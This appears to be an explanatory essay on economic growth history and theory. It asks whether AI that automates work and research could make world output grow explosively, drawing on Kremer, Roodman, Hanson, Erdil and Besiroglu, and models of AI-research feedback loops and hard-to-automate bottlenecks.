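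On either explanation, no technology since the 1870s has permanently raised the US growth rate, and each had something close to a level effect, a one-time rise in the level of output. But this record includes only a handful of major technologies, and people still did most of the thinking when using them.

### Why Japan, South Korea and China grew so fast

Some countries have grown much faster than the United States. Japan's economy grew by more than 9% a year from 1950 to 1973, and South Korea and China later averaged 8% to 10% for decades. Besiroglu cites East Asia as evidence that double-digit growth is possible.

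These countries could grow so fast because they started far behind. In 1950 the average income in Japan was about a fifth of the American level. Japanese firms could buy foreign machines and license foreign designs instead of inventing most of what they needed, as the company that became Sony did with the transistor. Workers moved from farms to factories, where they produced more, and high savings paid for the new equipment. By 1973 Japanese incomes had reached about two thirds of the American level. Growth then slowed to around 4% a year, and later to about 1%.

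Economists call this catch-up growth. The world as a whole can't grow this way, because there is no richer economy to copy. Clancy adds that economists don't usually attribute these booms to a sudden increase in the supply of intelligence, which is what advanced AI would provide.

The booms do show how fast a country can build. Capital grows at the rate

growth of capital = (investment share / capital–output ratio) − depreciation

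The investment share is the part of GDP that goes into new capital. The capital–output ratio is the value of all capital divided by a year's output, and it is around 3 in many countries. The table shows how much of its output a country must invest for its capital to grow at a given rate, if 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Growth of capital per year | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
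| 3% | 24% | 16% | 8% |
| 10% | 45% | 30% | 15% |
| 30% | 105% | 70% | 35% |

China invested about 45% of its GDP around 2010, close to the table's figure for 10% growth at a ratio of 3. Its electricity generation roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010.

Growth of 10% a year is therefore within the range of what builders and factories have already achieved. With the kind of capital countries have now, growing 30% a year would require investing more than their entire output. It would be possible only if each dollar of capital yielded two or three times as much output. Faster wear would raise the required investment. If a fifth of the capital wore out every year, as with chips that last five years, a country growing 30% a year would have to invest half its output even if it needed only one dollar of capital per dollar of annual output.

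AI could also change which countries can catch up. If AI systems produced useful designs much faster than firms could adopt them, every country would have a backlog of unused technology, as Japan did in 1950. Rich countries might then grow at East Asian rates for a while. Once they had worked through the backlog, growth would depend on how quickly new designs arrived.

### How a larger population led to faster growth

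For most of history, economic growth was mainly population growth, because most people lived barely above subsistence. The growth rates below are calculated from DeLong's (1998) estimates of world population.

| Period | Population in millions | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 2,470 |
| 1000 BC to year 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 570 |
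| Year 1 to 1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 1,560 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 730 |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 330 |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 140 |
| 1850 to 1900 | 1,200 to 1,800 | 0.81% | 85 |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1,800 to 2,500 | 0.66% | 105 |
| 1950 to 1998 | 2,500 to 6,000 | 1.8% | 38 |

Growth was about 60 times as fast in the last period as in the first, although it did not rise at every step.

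Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration with a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas allow the land to feed more people, and those people have still more ideas. In its simplest form, the model starts with output:

Y = A × P^*b*

Here A is the level of technology and P is the population. The exponent *b* is less than one because land is limited, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A × P^(*b* − 1).

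Kremer combined this with the theory of Thomas Malthus. Whenever income rises above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows until income is back at subsistence. Better technology therefore leads to more people instead of richer people. If *m* is the subsistence income, the population settles at

P = (A / *m*)^(1/(1 − *b*))

With *b* at 0.5, a 10% improvement in technology supports 21% more people. Population grows 1 / (1 − *b*) times as fast as technology.

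Kremer then assumed that each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful. An idea can spread to everyone without wearing out, so technology grows at a rate *q* × P, where *q* measures how inventive people are. Putting the two steps together gives

growth rate of population = *q* × P / (1 − *b*)

A population twice as large will grow twice as fast. This is the earlier equation for self-reinforcing growth, with the feedback strength *e* equal to 1.

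Kremer found that population data fitted this prediction over most of history. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. Regions that started with larger populations had faster growth in technology and population over the following millennia. This comparison doesn't depend on the exact shape of the world population curve. But it covers very few regions, and they also differed in the crops and animals available to farm.

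### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In 1960, three decades before Kremer, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they chose partly as a joke. In 2026 the world's population is about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year. If the growth rate had kept rising in proportion to population since 1968, it would now be about 5%.

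The loop broke because richer people began to have fewer children. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about 2.5 by the late 2010s, according to UN figures in Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The economist Oded Galor attributes this to new technology, which made education more valuable and so led parents to have fewer children and invest more in each. World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

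In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson explains how the same theory can account for both the long acceleration before about 1880 and the steady growth since. In the models he finds most plausible, ideas get harder to find, so a steady flow of them requires ever more people looking. Growth can accelerate if extra output leads to extra people, but it stays constant if population grows at a fixed rate regardless of output.

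Even with higher birth rates, population growth could not have kept accelerating for long, because biology limits it to a few percent a year, as Besiroglu notes. For economic growth to accelerate again, something other than people would have to turn higher output into more ideas, and AI that can do research is the obvious candidate.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* sees nothing to explain, since models of early growth usually stop working at some point. This is a fair criticism of simply extending the curve, but a weaker objection to the mechanism, because economists know which step failed and can ask whether AI could replace that step.

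### Roodman's model and the year 2047

Roodman studied total output instead of population, because he considers it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His main data series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people producing $400 each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. His model is roughly

growth rate of output = *s* × Y^B + δ + random shocks

The first term is the feedback from the size of the economy, and *s* sets its scale. The second, δ, accounts for gradual losses, such as forgotten knowledge. The shocks represent events like plagues and wars, and their effects carry forward, so a plague in one century can delay an invention in the next. B is the feedback strength, written as *e* above.

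Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then simulated thousands of futures starting from 2019 output. In nearly all of them, output reached infinity, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either side.

Moderate errors in the ancient data barely change this date. When Roodman scaled the early estimates down or up by as much as their uncertainty allows, the median moved to 2050 or 2043. Recent data matter more. When he stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, and adding the next nineteen years of ordinary growth delayed it by sixteen years. With DeLong's output figures, also stopped in 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed.

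World growth has fallen well behind the model's path. On a smooth path where output reaches infinity in 2047, the growth rate is 1 / (0.55 × years remaining). In 2026, with 21 years left, that would be almost 9%, but the OECD forecasts 3.2%. Starting from 3.2% with the same feedback strength, output would reach infinity in about 57 years, around 2083.

Roodman's own tests also found a poor fit in the modern period. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger jump than the earlier trend implied. In the same test, output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, while the percentiles since 1990 have all been low. If growth had accelerated smoothly, with independent shocks, the errors would not come in runs like this.

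He does not take the infinity literally. Real innovations take time to spread, and the model leaves out natural resources. When he added natural resources to a related model and let growth deplete them, output took off and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth.

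### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few separate jumps. He divides two million years of world output into three modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. In his preferred fit, the hunting economy doubled about every 225,000 years and the farming economy about every 900 years. An industrial economy doubles about every six years once the transition is complete.

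Each mode of growth was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a fourth mode continued the pattern, the economy would double every few days or weeks. Hanson thought this might happen within a century, though he called the evidence weak.

Hanson's extrapolation is weak because the size of the next jump is based on only two earlier ones. The result also depends heavily on how fast the economy grows in the industrial mode. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an earlier message by Hanson about this work, put the doubling time at 15 years for the industrial mode and anywhere from a month to four years for the next mode. At the slow end, growth would be 19% a year, well below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. At the fast end, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Output actually took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, about three times the six years in Hanson's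 later fit.

### Garfinkel's objection to the early data

Kremer and Roodman need reliable estimates of ancient growth to show that growth accelerated smoothly. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (Garfinkel 2020) concludes that most of those estimates are extremely unreliable. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains that rise at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years.

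Using several data sets doesn't solve the problem, because they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 population atlas for the period before 1500. Roodman also used that atlas, and he filled gaps in the early income data by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows world income per person falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians believe that European incomes rose after the Black Death.

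In DeLong's figures, whether population growth sped up or slowed down after year 1 depends on the population estimate for that year. With the estimate of 170 million, population grew 2.5-fold from year 1 to 1500. At the same rate, it would have grown about 450-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but the estimates show only 42-fold growth, so growth sped up. If the true population in year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, it grew only 1.67-fold by 1500. That rate implies 30-fold growth over the earlier period, compared with 64-fold in the adjusted figures, so growth would have slowed down. An error that large is quite possible, since one widely used database gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for that year.

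The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Garfinkel, accepted that these data are too noisy to use, but pointed out that discarding them leaves both theories without support from that period. He still prefers continuous acceleration with random variation, partly because growth kept rising after 1500, when the data are better. A theory of three separate modes also has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel replied that the rise after 1500 could itself be one long transition. The spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas may have caused some of it.

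Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth was proportional to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model, which requires B to equal 1. But growth accelerates whenever B is above zero. Garfinkel's estimate from population data before 1700 ranges from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both zero, meaning no acceleration, and values high enough to produce infinite output in a finite time. The data before 1700 therefore don't show whether growth was accelerating.

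Roodman also accepted that growth may have risen in separate jumps, but he doesn't find this reassuring, because Hanson's growth modes imply another jump. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* likewise calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

### What history can say about AI

Electricity and computers are the better guide to AI that speeds up some tasks and leaves the rest to people. They suggest that such AI would add around one percentage point to annual growth for a decade or so, perhaps after a delay, without permanently changing the growth rate. This is close to the higher task-based estimates, which rest on a different kind of evidence.

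Clancy thinks the same record is evidence against explosive growth from more advanced AI. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand. Firms could make as many of these machines as they wanted, and the workers moved to other jobs, but growth did not accelerate. Besiroglu replies that each of those machines automated a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere, whereas AI that could do everything a person can might take over many tasks at once. If he is right about the technology, there is no comparable case in the last 150 years.

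World economic growth has accelerated before, but nobody can use that history to predict when it will next accelerate. Growth was far slower for most of the past, so a rate of 2% or 3% a year is not fixed. Even on Garfinkel's view, growth has jumped at least once. World output doubled about 15 times between 10,000 BC and 2019, so one jump in that time would suggest about a 7% chance of another during the next doubling, which takes 23 years at current rates. A single event can't support a precise figure, and this calculation ignores everything people know about AI.

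Kremer's explanation of past growth is more useful than the curve he fitted to it. If ideas drive growth and only people produce ideas, low birth rates will keep growth steady or slow it down. If AI systems can also produce ideas, and extra output pays for more AI systems, the main reason growth stopped accelerating no longer applies.

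## When growth theory predicts an explosion

Economists can calculate how strong the feedback from output to ideas would have to be for AI to make growth accelerate. They use a model in which capital grows through investment and ideas grow through research.

### Investment with a fixed number of workers

The usual starting point is a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. Output is

Y = A × K^*a* × L^(1 − *a*)

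where K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and *a* is capital's share of income, about a third. The earlier equation for capital growth becomes

growth of capital = *s* × Y / K − δ

where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest, and δ is depreciation.

Suppose capital is worth three years' output, people invest 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 3.3% a year. But if the number of workers and the technology stay the same, doubling capital raises output by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26). Output per dollar of capital falls from 33 cents a year to 21, and capital growth drops to about 0.25% a year. Capital stops growing at 2.15 times its original size, when output is up 29%. Investing a larger share of output would raise that final level, but growth would still stop.

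Growth stops because firms can invest in more machines but not in more workers. Eventually each worker has so much equipment that another machine adds very little. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that capital accumulation can't be the main source of long-run growth while capital and labour complement each other. AI that only makes machines more productive faces the same limit, because it has the same effect as adding machines.

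### When machines can do all the work

Now suppose that AI systems and robots can do every task that workers do. New capital then adds workers as well as tools, so doubling the capital doubles output:

Y = B × K

growth = *s* × B − δ

B is the output from each unit of capital, and it no longer falls as capital accumulates. Growth therefore stays constant, though not necessarily fast. With the numbers above, where B is one third, growth would be 3.3% a year forever. It would be 20% if each dollar of capital yielded a dollar of output a year, and 30% if it yielded $1.40.

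The growth rate therefore depends on how cheaply machines can replace workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated it with a model in which people invest in both ordinary capital and AI workers, and technology doesn't improve. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

where *c* is the cost of an AI system that does one worker's job. For *c* they started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. That much computing hardware cost about $15,000 at the time. With AI workers at that price, the economy would need to save 20% of its output, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries.

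Rearranging their formula gives the growth rate at other costs:

growth = 30% × *s* × ($150,000 / *c*)^0.7

| Cost per AI worker | Growth per year with 20% saving |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $50,000 | 13% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $5,000 | 65% |

Erdil and Besiroglu leave out depreciation because they assume it is far below 30% a year, so these rates are too high if AI workers wear out quickly. If AI hardware loses 20% of its value each year and other capital loses 5%, growth in the $15,000 case falls from 30% to about 15%. The $15,000 figure also depends on software being as efficient as the brain, and it covers computing but not the robot bodies that physical jobs would need.

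Growth in this economy can rise gradually if people keep improving technology. If B improved by 1% a year, growth would rise from 20% to about 22% over ten years, ignoring depreciation. For growth itself to cause faster growth, the machines have to produce the improvements too.

### Adding ideas

Any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second factory needs its own machines, but it can use the same designs as the first. A company that doubles its machines and workers can double its output without any new ideas, so if its designs also improve, its output can more than double. Economists call this increasing returns.

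Suppose capital does the research, and write the flow of new ideas as

new ideas per year = K^*m* × A^*f*

The exponent *m* describes how the number of new ideas rises with the amount of research done at one time. If *m* is 1, twice as many machines doing research find twice as many ideas. If the machines duplicate one another's work, *m* is lower. The exponent *f* describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas help researchers find new ones, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas.

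The two growth rates, leaving out depreciation, are

*g*_A = K^*m* / A^(1 − *f*)

*g*_K = *s* × A × L^(1 − *a*) / K^(1 − *a*)

The growth rate of technology rises if the top of its fraction grows faster than the bottom, which means *m* × *g*_K > (1 − *f*) × *g*_A. With the number of workers fixed, the growth rate of capital rises if *g*_A > (1 − *a*) × *g*_K. Both rates rise together when *g*_A / *g*_K is above 1 − *a* and below *m* / (1 − *f*). Such a ratio exists only if

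*m* > (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*)

When this condition for accelerating growth holds, the ratio settles between the two limits and both growth rates keep rising. If the inequality is reversed, growth fades. On the right-hand side, 1 − *f* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and 1 − *a* measures how quickly extra capital loses its value.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 how much harder ideas have become to find in the United States. By their figures, research effort has to grow by about 3.1% for each 1% of TFP growth. If *m* is 1, then 1 − *f* is 3.1, and the condition becomes

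1 > 3.1 × (1 − *a*)

so *a* has to be above 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu get the same threshold by writing the condition as *a* + *m* / (1 − *f*) > 1, where *m* / (1 − *f*), the return to research, is 1 / 3.1 = 0.32.

| Capital's share, *a* | *a* + 0.32 | Growth with a fixed population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (today) | 0.65 | Fades |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | Fades |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | Constant |
| 0.80 | 1.12 | Accelerates |
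| 1.00 | 1.32 | Accelerates |

Growth can therefore accelerate even if up to 32% of income still goes to workers, landowners and others who supply things that investment can't increase. But machines' share of income would have to roughly double.

Growth can accelerate slowly even when the condition is met. With full automation and these values of *m* and *f*, the feedback strength *e* is about 0.2, so an economy already growing at 15% a year would take about 17 years to reach 30%.

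The example also assumes that 3.1, a figure from a period when people did the research, would still apply when machines do it. It keeps the exponents constant however much capital there is, which rules out any essential task that only people can do. Setting *m* to 1 assumes that machines never duplicate one another's work.

### Why automation would replace population growth

In semi-endogenous growth theory, ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires ever more researchers and, in the long run, a growing population. With full automation, people can invest in researchers just as they invest in factories.

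The table shows what the equations imply if population grows by 1% a year.

| | People do the research | Capital does the research |
|---|---|---|
| People and capital make goods | 1.5% a year | 1.9% a year |
| Capital alone makes goods | *s* × B − δ, rising gradually | Accelerating growth |

Actual growth has been faster than 1.5%, partly because a rising share of people have worked in research. Automating research alone adds only 0.4 percentage points to growth, because capital's share of goods production is still a third and a shortage of workers soon limits what investment can add. In a later version of their review, Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not be.

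Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that automating research could lead to faster growth or even infinite output in finite time, but that essential tasks could hold growth back even when nearly everything else is automated. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found that a wide range of models of recent growth also produce explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. AI would then play the role that population played before about 1880.

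Without such AI, the same theory implies that economic growth will slow as population growth slows. Davidson considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible this century. Even without these models, he thinks 120 years of steady growth is too short to rule out another rise in the growth rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu support semi-endogenous theory partly because it explains why growth stopped accelerating when population no longer rose with output. If good institutions are the main cause of growth, as some economists argue, a larger workforce of machines would be less likely to cause explosive growth.

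They also describe how explosive growth could occur without any lasting feedback. If AI automated most work within a few years, output could jump to a much higher level. Even if growth then returned to normal, making this a level effect, a tenfold rise over eight years would mean growth of 33% a year during that period.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth. They think regulation could keep growth below the explosive range, but that this would generally require lasting cooperation between countries. Shortages of land and energy could also limit growth, but people who raise that objection rarely estimate how large the economy could get before the shortages stopped it. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

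### Feedback confined to AI research

An AI company could start a smaller version of this loop before the rest of the economy does. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, and those copies find further improvements. Other technologies have had similar loops. For example, engineers design new chips with tools that run on old ones. AI might differ because it could take over a growing share of the work, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

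Let S be the efficiency of the software and C a fixed quantity of chips. The company then has the equivalent of C × S researchers, and

new software ideas per year = (C × S)^*m* × S^*f*

Dividing by S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(*m* + *f* − 1). This rate rises as software improves if *m* > 1 − *f*, that is, if the return to research is above 1.

The condition for a software explosion is harder to meet than the condition for the whole economy, because the stock of chips can't grow. If software research had the return of 0.32 that Bloom found for the US economy, software progress would fade. The case for a software explosion therefore depends on software research having returns more than three times as high as research in general.

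The loop gets stronger if it includes other kinds of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one helps the others. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software discoveries by 0.6%, and a 1% improvement in chips speeds them up by another 0.5%. If chip research responds in the same way, neither field can accelerate by itself. But when both improve by 1%, discoveries in each speed up by 1.1%, which is enough for both to accelerate. Extra output also pays for more research, which strengthens the feedback. In one of the paper's simulations, output becomes infinite within six years even though only 5% of tasks outside software research are automated.

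Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to find out whether the loop in AI research is already strong enough. They write its strength as a product:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product is above 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. By their rough calculation, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for that to happen. Since coding agents launched, the figure has been about 9%, though it has been rising.

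At 9%, the loop is about 60% as strong as it needs to be for an explosion. It would still speed up progress, because each improvement would lead to a further improvement 0.6 times as large, then 0.36 times, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original. If the strength stayed at 0.6, a given growth in staff and computing power would eventually produce 2.5 times as much software progress as without the loop. But the 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and developers have overestimated this speedup in experiments.

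Cunningham and colleagues show that machines able to design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, because ideas can get harder to find faster than the machines improve. I. J. Good, who first described such an explosion in 1965, thought it would certainly follow. Progress can also accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. A further tenfold improvement in that process only reduces the total to 50.5, because the other process still needs 50.

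### Efficiency, capability and the time between generations

The models that treat software progress as adding more copies of an AI researcher leave out how good each copy is. They imply that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, which is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

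Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for progress to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, the research is limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and the lower of the two has to be above 1.

The central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval: 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Tadepalli derived the capability estimate from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and from assumptions about how common long tasks are in research. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that vary all the uncertain inputs. That share is 0% among the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

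At the central estimate, a return of 1.07, progress would accelerate slowly. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate of AI technology by about 5%. A fairly small error in the estimate could mean that progress would gradually slow down instead.

Tadepalli's results are compatible with those of Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. Tadepalli's condition describes what happens eventually if AI keeps taking over more tasks at the recent rate. Tadepalli counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, so the model leaves out any shortage of chips for training and experiments.

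Even if progress accelerates, it need not become infinite on any date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example

growth of capability per year = A × log(A)

where A is the level of capability. The percentage growth rate rises without limit, but A is still finite after any number of years. Most economic models leave out such paths because they assume that growth depends on A raised to a fixed power.

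Ord also discusses generation time, the time one AI system takes to produce the next. Suppose it is always six months, and the improvements are tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. Capability is a million times its original level after 18 months, but it is finite at every date because only a finite number of generations have passed. If the first generation instead took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into a single year. Training and testing a model take time, so at some point generation times can't get any shorter. Ord expects the acceleration to end around then, when capability could already be very high.

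Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a company with a billion AI researchers may gain little from a second billion. The author still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

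### Why output might not follow software

The loop inside an AI company requires only that AI gets better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities like this from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI may improve fastest at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster or solving mathematics problems. It could keep improving at such work while making little progress at running a hospital or managing a construction site.

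Software efficiency can then explode while output rises only a little. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in efficiency raises output by 10%, the next by 5%, the one after by 2.5%, and so on. After a thousandfold improvement, output is 18% higher. Even an infinite improvement would raise it by only about 21%, which is a level effect.

Output is more likely to accelerate if the improvements apply to most jobs. Better software could then reduce the computing each AI worker needs. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, cutting the cost of an AI worker tenfold raises the growth rate fivefold. But this faster growth requires AI workers that can do the jobs, and investment in the buildings, machines and robots that go with them.

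AI may need the economy to grow before it can learn some of those jobs. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which businesses produce training data as they work. AI trained on a law firm's cases gets better at legal work, so the firm uses AI more and produces more data. Data from one kind of work can also help AI learn another.

With a fixed amount of capital, people's share of tasks keeps falling late in this process, but each halving takes longer than the one before. If firms can also invest in more capital, growth in the model becomes explosive, even with steeply diminishing returns to data. AI companies already have a small version of this loop when they spend their revenue on more chips and data, which can make AI improve faster long before GDP growth changes noticeably.

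### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether an economy heading for explosive growth would show it in the statistics beforehand. The most important number in his model is the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs. If it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as computing gets cheaper. Because computing is the fastest-improving part of the economy, its growing share raises overall growth even if computing improves no faster than before.

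The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates, but capital's share of income rises slowly. At this elasticity, a 1% increase in effective computing raises computing's income relative to the rest of the economy by only about 0.2%. If computing started with 5% of income and its effective quantity grew by 10% a year, its share would be about 6% after ten years and 12% after fifty. Extra investment would make the share rise faster.

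Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with the data. One was that productivity growth would speed up, but it was slowing down. Another was that capital's share of income would rise towards 100%. In the 2015 version of the paper, four of the six predictions had the wrong sign, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. He published the paper in a journal in 2021. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, gives its conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

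US productivity growth has picked up since the end of 2019, but only to about its average since 1947, so the same test still wouldn't show the sustained acceleration the model predicts.

The tests are better evidence about recent technology than about future AI. They could detect computers gradually taking over a larger share of the economy, but they would give little warning if AI systems went from assisting workers to replacing them within a few years, because the elasticity in earlier data would no longer apply. Explosive growth may not need an elasticity above 1 at the start. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, growth can explode even when labour and capital are poor substitutes in the economy as a whole, because AI keeps learning more of the individual tasks.

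### Which numbers economists have measured

Economists know some of the numbers in these models from decades of data, but had to guess others.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income today | About one third | National accounts |
| Return to research in the whole economy | 0.32 | Estimate from US research by people |
| Benefit of more research at one time, *m* | 1 | Assumption |
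| Cost of an AI worker | $15,000 | Estimate of the brain's computing power |
| Growth in software efficiency | 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year | Conflicting estimates |
| Effect of one index point on AI research productivity | 9% | Reports of engineers' speedups |
| How well AI labour can replace computing for experiments | Unknown | Inconclusive estimates |
| Effect of software progress on the wider economy | Unknown | Assumptions |

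The disagreement about software efficiency is especially important because the return to research could be above or below 1, depending on which estimate is right. When growth is steady, the return equals the log growth rate of efficiency divided by the log growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models, so if staff get a weight of one third and chips two thirds, research effort has grown about threefold a year.

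| Growth in software efficiency per year | Implied return to research |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

The two lowest growth rates come from the same study, which found that efficiency improves faster for large models than for small ones. The 3-fold estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, while the two highest estimates cover every stage of development. The estimates therefore differ partly because they measure different things.

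A return above 1 is enough only if more AI researchers can do more research without extra chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If labour still accounts for a third of research spending and the computing for experiments stays fixed, 1% more AI labour adds only about 0.33% to research effort. The return would then have to be above 3, which is higher than any value in the table. Better software might also reduce the computing that experiments need, which would lower that threshold.

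AI companies could settle some of this by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for the amount of computing used to train recent models, a breakdown of research spending, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. No public figure exists for how much computing power the companies use to run AI systems that do research.

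## Why hard-to-automate tasks slow growth

Most models that produce explosive growth assume that machines can do all the work. If a few essential tasks still need people, or need land and energy that nobody can supply quickly, those tasks limit how much the automated ones can add. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this point.

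### The weak-link formula

A restaurant that buys a machine to cook ten times as many dishes can't serve ten times as many customers with the same waiters. Economists describe this kind of production with the formula

Y = [a₁ × Y₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + a₂ × Y₂^((σ − 1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks. If every amount starts at 1, each *a* equals that task's initial share of spending. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

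Y = 1 / (a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …)

Suppose cooking and serving each account for half of the restaurant's costs. Ten times as much cooking multiplies output by 1 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 1.8, and a thousand times as much multiplies it by 1.998, but no amount of cooking by the machine would double it.

Economists also call these O-ring models, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Michael Kremer developed the theory in 1993.

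### How much unlimited AI could add

Now suppose AI makes some tasks unlimited while the amount of every other task stays the same. Let *s* be the share of spending on the unlimited tasks. Because σ is below one, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the terms for these tasks shrink to zero as their amounts grow. The remaining terms add up to 1 − *s*, and output rises to

Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

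When σ is 0.5, this equals 1 / (1 − *s*). In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. Unlimited free software would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5, but by only 0.9% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer.

The table shows how many times as large output becomes.

| Share of spending that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
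|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
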